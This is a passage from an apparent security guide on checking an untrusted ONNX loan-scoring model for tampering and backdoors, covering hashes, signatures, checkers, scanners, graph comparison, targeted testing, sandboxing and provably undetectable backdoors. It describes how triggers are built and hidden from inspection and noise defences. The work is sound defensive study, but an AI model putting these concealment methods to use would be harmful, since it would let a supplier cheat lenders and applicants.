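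| Sandbox | What can the program reach if something goes wrong? | No effect on the scores |

If the company had added the nodes itself before computing the hash, the file would pass the first check too.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same number. Computing a hash doesn't involve parsing the model, so the bank can do it before any ONNX software opens the file.

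A digital signature also shows who approved the hash. The company signs the hash with a private key, and the bank verifies the signature with the matching public key. The bank has to get that public key, or the expected hash, from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

ONNX's model downloader, `onnx.hub.load()`, fetched models from GitHub repositories. If it did not recognise a repository as trusted, it printed a warning and waited for the user to type "y". According to GitHub's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()* (2026), a flaw let the setting `silent=True` skip both the warning and the question. An automated program with this setting would load whatever the owner of an untrusted repository had put there.

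The function also compared the model's SHA-256 hash with a published list, but the list was in the same repository as the model. Anyone who could replace the model could also replace its hash, and the check would still pass.

NVD's *CVE-2026-28500* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions up to 1.20.1 as affected. GitHub lists a pre-release of 1.21.0 as the first fixed version and describes the repair as "removing the feature". GitHub rates the flaw High, but bases that rating only on a loss of confidentiality, not integrity. This seems backwards, because an ONNX graph can't normally run commands when it loads, so a swapped model is more likely to give wrong answers than to steal secrets.

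The optional checksum for external data can reveal accidental damage, but it is weak protection against tampering. The ONNX file contains the checksum, so an attacker who can edit that file can also update the checksum. It also uses SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have made different files with the same hash.

The ONNX project signs its software packages and added records of how it built them in version 1.22.0. These help the bank confirm that its copy of the library is genuine, but they don't cover the models the bank opens with it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a general model-signing tool. It hashes every file in a model's folder, so one signature can cover the graph, the weights file and any operator library.

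### What a graph hash has to cover

A hash of the `.onnx` file covers everything in that file, but not weights stored in a separate file. It also changes even if someone only edits a comment. A supplier who exports the same model twice may get two different hashes, because the exporter can record a new version number or different source line numbers. Protocol Buffers also doesn't guarantee that different programs will write the same message as the same bytes.

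A graph hash tries to ignore such details and cover only what affects the result. One way to build it is to start with the inputs and weights and work forwards. If H is an ordinary hash function, each initializer gets

h(initializer) = H(type, shape, values)

and each node gets

h(node) = H(domain, operator, version, attributes, h(input 1), h(input 2), …)

In the toy model, the hash of the scores S depends on the hashes of A, W2 and B2. The hash of A depends on H, which depends on X, W1 and B1. The final hash therefore covers every calculation that leads to S, but not the names of the values along the way.

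| Change to the toy model | Hash of the `.onnx` file | Hash of the weights | Graph hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the intermediate value H | Changes | Same | Same |
| Connect layer2 to H instead of A | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Set layer2's alpha to −1 | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Replace the weights in `toy.data` | Same | Changes | Changes |

Attributes matter because changing one can alter a model's decisions without adding a node or changing a connection. In the third row, setting alpha to −1 makes layer2 compute −A·W2 + B2, which would turn many approvals into refusals. The last row assumes that the supplier stores the weights as external data and that the hashing program reads those weights.

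The hash has to include the bodies of model-local functions. If the company had wrapped Gemm and Relu in a function called DenseRelu, an attacker could rewrite the function's body while the main graph still contained a single DenseRelu node. The hash also has to include any subgraphs inside If and Loop nodes. For a custom operator such as Calibrate, it can cover the name but not the native code, so the bank has to hash the library separately.

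Even a well-designed graph hash changes after some harmless exports. An exporter may fold a constant, merge two nodes, write LayerNormalization as several simpler operators, or write a + b as b + a. The model still computes the same function, apart from rounding.

The bank therefore needs both kinds of hash. A hash of the exact bytes is better for checking a delivered file, because it doesn't depend on how a program interprets the file. If a tensor has numbers in two fields, for example, the byte hash covers both sets, whereas a graph hash might cover only the set that ONNX Runtime ignores. A graph hash is more useful for comparing two exports of what should be the same model.

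Schulz and colleagues recommend a public registry of hashes for verified graphs, along with automatic comparisons each time an organisation redeploys a model. A registry would suit public models that thousands of people download, but it would do little for a private loan model, because the company holds the only reference copy.

### What the checker tests

The ONNX checker tests whether a file follows the rules of the format, for example that a node's inputs exist before the node uses them and that a standard operator has valid attributes. The altered loan model passes because Gather, Equal, Cast, Mul and Add are standard operators used in ordinary ways. The checker has no record of what the company intended the model to compute, so it can't detect an unwanted calculation.

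The checker also misses some malformed files. For tensors that pack several small numbers into each byte, version 1.22.0 added a test that the amount of stored data fits the declared shape. For example, a tensor of 1,000 four-bit numbers needs 500 bytes. The same release corrected how the checker measures a model's total size, because it had used a Python function that also counts the memory Python needs to manage the data.

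ONNX acknowledged in its February draft that it had formally verified only a limited part of the checker and of shape inference. Passing the checker is therefore good evidence that a file is not badly damaged, but weaker evidence that every program will read it correctly.

The checker is itself native code that reads untrusted input, so the bank should run it on a machine where a crash or compromise would do little harm.

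### Scanners

A scanner searches a file for patterns that its developers associate with attacks. Some are easy to define, such as operators from unfamiliar domains, absolute file paths and precompiled nodes, and a scanner will seldom be wrong about whether a file contains them.

Backdoors made of standard operators are harder to check for. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, a guide to the security company's scan results, says an architectural backdoor is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. The company has a separate warning category for ONNX files that contain one, and advises anyone who gets the warning to look at the graph in Netron or contact the model's creator.

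JFrog, another security company, describes a similar category in *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*. It classes the danger as arising when someone queries the model rather than when a program loads it, which is when pickle files are dangerous. ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, was built to find unsafe code in formats such as pickle. A search for unsafe code would not catch the loan model's extra nodes.

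The altered loan model fits Palo Alto Networks' description because it has a path from X to S that avoids both Gemm nodes. Many models without a backdoor also fit it. A ResNet has connections that skip layers, and a language model may compare each token with a padding token, then use the result to adjust its attention scores. That adjustment can use the operators Equal, Cast, Mul and Add in a similar order to the backdoor. A scanner that flagged every such path would produce many false alarms.

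Neither company's description includes error rates, so their ability to detect these backdoors is unproven. The bank would need to know how many backdoored models the scanner misses and how many clean ones it flags. Suppose one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. In a million models, it would flag 90 with backdoors and 9,999 without, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be correct.

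According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Protect AI's scanner Guardian examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures don't show how many of the reports were correct. They cover every kind of problem, and the survey doesn't give a separate count for backdoors in ONNX files.

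Guardian flagged `SoccerTwos.onnx` for a suspected backdoor, although nobody has publicly shown a trigger that works. If the bank receives such a warning, it should find the nodes that caused it and ask the supplier what those nodes do.

### Comparison with a trusted graph

If the bank has a trusted copy of the model, it can compare the file with that copy instead of searching for suspicious patterns. For the altered loan model, the comparison would list five new nodes, their constants and the new name S0 for layer2's output. The constants include the 7 and the pair (10, 0), which together are almost enough to work out the attack.

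Comparing a model file with the original works for large models too. For the edited version of Gemma-2B that leaked data between users, a reviewer would have to read only the 19 added operators.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) proposed a trusted graph as a defence against a different attack. The attacker changes the code that computes a model's loss during training, so that the model learns a backdoor as well as its normal task. Each part added to the loss requires at least one extra run through the model, and these runs appear in the computational graph that the training software uses to calculate gradients.

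An expert builds, checks and signs the correct graph. The training program compares its graph with the signed one at every iteration, because an attack can succeed even if it is active in only some of them. Counting the loss nodes isn't enough, since the attacker's code can calculate a loss without calling the usual functions. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype of this check and knew of no efficient way to evade it without making the model less accurate.

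The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and that nobody can tamper with the trusted graph. For a finished ONNX model, one comparison before loading could replace the repeated checks, because the stored graph doesn't change from run to run. The second assumption is harder to meet, because a dishonest company can sign a backdoored graph and the bank's copy will match it.

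The bank may still have another model to compare the file with. If the company says it fine-tuned a public model, the bank can export that model with the same tool and look for structural differences. The bank can also compare each update with the version it has already reviewed. If the company says it only retrained the weights, any new node needs an explanation.

According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, graph comparison frequently fails against backdoors whose parts are spread across many layers. This is a reasonable concern for tools that look for one unusual block, or for a bank whose reference copy came from a different exporter. But if the bank has an exact original, a complete comparison will list every added node, though the reviewer may still not see what the nodes do together.

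### How well people find backdoors

Without a trusted copy to compare the file with, someone has to read the graph and decide whether it makes sense. A small study suggests that people do this badly when they have little time.

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, including five undergraduates and five PhD candidates. In the first part of the study, participants saw Python code for pairs of image models, spent a minute on each model and chose the one they preferred. Nobody had told them about backdoors. In 36 of these comparisons, one model had a backdoor, and participants chose it 12 times (33%).

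That result is hard to interpret because the two models in each pair also had different designs. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, while four of five preferred a backdoored Swin Transformer to a clean MaxViT. Participants' choices depended more on familiarity and coding style than on the backdoor. Comparing clean and backdoored versions of the same model would have given better evidence.

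In the second part, which is more relevant to the bank, participants had two minutes to point out anything suspicious in a model, and they identified the backdoor in 37% of cases. Language models did better. Langford and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for meaningful statistics. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes the participants as professional reviewers, which makes the result sound stronger than it is.

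An attacker can also design a backdoor to escape the notice of someone reading the file. Briglia and colleagues kept theirs small and placed it among ordinary model operations to make it less likely to look suspicious in a routine inspection.

Langford and colleagues showed their participants Python source code, so the study doesn't measure how well people can inspect an ONNX graph in Netron. A graph may be harder to read because it has far more parts. The study's backdoors typically needed only about nine extra lines of Python, but each line can become several nodes among thousands. However, those nodes must appear in the graph, whereas the PyTorch summary that the researchers printed for a backdoored model listed only the normal layers, because the backdoor consisted of plain arithmetic between them.

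A bank's reviewer would also have more than two minutes, and can work backwards from each output instead of reading the nodes in order. In the altered loan model, S comes from an Add node. One of its inputs traces back through both layers, as expected, but the other traces back through Mul, Cast, Equal and Gather to the third feature, bypassing the original weights. The reviewer can then ask the company why the third feature has its own route to the score.

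### Tests on chosen inputs

Random tests are unlikely to find a rare trigger, but the bank can choose test inputs based on what the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds a node that compares an input with 7, the bank can run the same application with that input set to 6, 7 and 8. A jump of 10 in the approval score at 7 alone would confirm that the nodes do something odd.

The bank can also vary each feature systematically without knowing anything about the graph. If the third feature can be any whole number from 0 to 50, it takes 51 runs to try them all for one applicant. The toy model has only three features, so the bank could even try every combination of 100 values for each:

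100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 inputs

At 1,000 inputs per second, testing all of the roughly one million possible inputs would take about 17 minutes. With 20 features, there would be 10⁴⁰ inputs, which is too many to test. Testing every input is therefore realistic for a small model with a few whole-number inputs, but not for one that reads pictures or text.

Tests should include the conditions in which the model will be used. If the bank plans to score several applicants in one batch, it should run the Batch Isolation Checker at the batch sizes its server uses, because testing one applicant at a time can't reveal a leak between applicants.

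### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Better tools would not solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape any practical test, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their example is also a bank, which pays an outside firm to train a model for loan decisions. If the firm is dishonest, it could sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

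A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that the supplier trained honestly. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Whether a backdoor meets this definition depends on how much the inspector can see.

If the inspector can only send inputs and read the answers, the attacker can hide a backdoor in any model by using digital signatures:

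1. The attacker creates a pair of keys, puts the public one in the model and keeps the private one.
2. For each input, the model tests whether some of the input's less important digits form a valid signature for the rest.
3. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives its normal one.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one application is not valid for another. The toy model is too small for this attack because its three 32-bit inputs hold only 96 bits, and a common type of signature takes 512.

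This guarantee no longer holds once the inspector can read the graph. The signature test has to be somewhere in the ONNX file, and an inspector who found it could remove it without knowing the private key.

The second result is more troubling for a bank that has the whole file. Some training methods draw random numbers, keep them as fixed weights, and train only the part of the model that follows. In the attack described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, then uses the agreed data and follows the training method exactly. The finished model has no extra nodes, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from an honestly trained one, even with the training data and all the weights.

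The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Why detection is hard |
|---|---|
| Random Fourier features, which pass the input through randomly chosen waves | An inspector would have to solve a problem linked to lattices, which many modern encryption schemes rely on |
| A network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | An inspector would have to find a faint hidden pattern in random-looking data |

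The proof rules out a scanner that could read any model's weights and certify that the model has no backdoor, unless the mathematical assumptions turn out to be wrong. It doesn't show that someone can hide a backdoor this way in an ordinary deep network, where training changes all the weights, and it doesn't make the loan model's five extra nodes undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues examine three ways the bank could try to disable a backdoor it can't find. One is to have the supplier prove that it followed the agreed training method. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from, because they could contain the backdoor. This approach suits a supplier who provides only computing power better than one who designs the model.

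Fine-tuning is less reliable, since the signature backdoor can survive it. A third option is to add random noise to each input and combine the results of several runs. If the noise changed a 7 to 7.03, the loan model's test for exactly 7 would fail. However, the bank has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that withstands it. Too much noise would also make decisions about honest applicants unreliable.

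### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. ONNX has none built in, so this protection has to come from the operating system or containers.

The restrictions should match the dangers of a model file. If the program can read only the model's folder, an external-data path that points elsewhere can't expose the bank's passwords. A memory limit stops a file that calls for petabytes of memory, and a time limit stops an endless Loop node. Blocking network access makes it harder for a malicious operator library to send out customer records. The bank should run models from different suppliers in separate processes.

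Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let hostile code escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and usually isolates programs more strongly, but it uses more memory and runs more slowly.

A sandbox can't prevent a bad loan decision, because it has to output the scores the bank needs, and a triggered approval looks like any other. It also doesn't separate the data of two applicants in the same batch, because that data is already in the same process.

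### A procedure for an untrusted file

The bank can combine these checks in an order that delays running the model for as long as possible:

| Step | What to do | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolate | Put the delivery in an empty folder on a virtual machine with current software, no network access and no customer data | A flaw that lets hostile code escape |
| 2. Verify | Compare the hash of every file with a signed list, using a public key obtained separately | A dishonest supplier, or tampering before the company signed the list |
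| 3. List the contents | Read the graph without its external data, and list operator domains, functions, file paths, precompiled nodes and tensors with two filled value fields | Harmful behaviour made from standard operators |
| 4. Check and scan | Run the ONNX checker, then a scanner that covers ONNX graphs | A valid but hostile graph that matches no known pattern |
| 5. Compare | Explain every difference from a trusted copy, or trace each output back to the inputs if there is no copy | A reviewer's mistake, or a backdoor in the weights |
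| 6. Test | Use real applications, systematic changes to each feature and any constants that looked odd in step 5 | A trigger that none of the inputs contains |
| 7. Deploy | Run the approved files in a sandbox with a fixed version of the runtime and its extensions | A wrong decision, or a fault added by the compiler or runtime |

For the reading in step 3, the bank can call `onnx.load()` in Python with `load_external_data=False`, which avoids opening the weights file. The bank should reject any custom operator, precompiled node or outside path that the company can't justify, because the later steps reveal little about native or compiled code.

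The bank has to repeat the procedure from step 1 for each new delivery. If only the runtime has changed, it can repeat the tests without redoing the file review. For large loans, it could also have a person confirm each approval, which would limit the losses from a trigger that went undetected in all seven steps.
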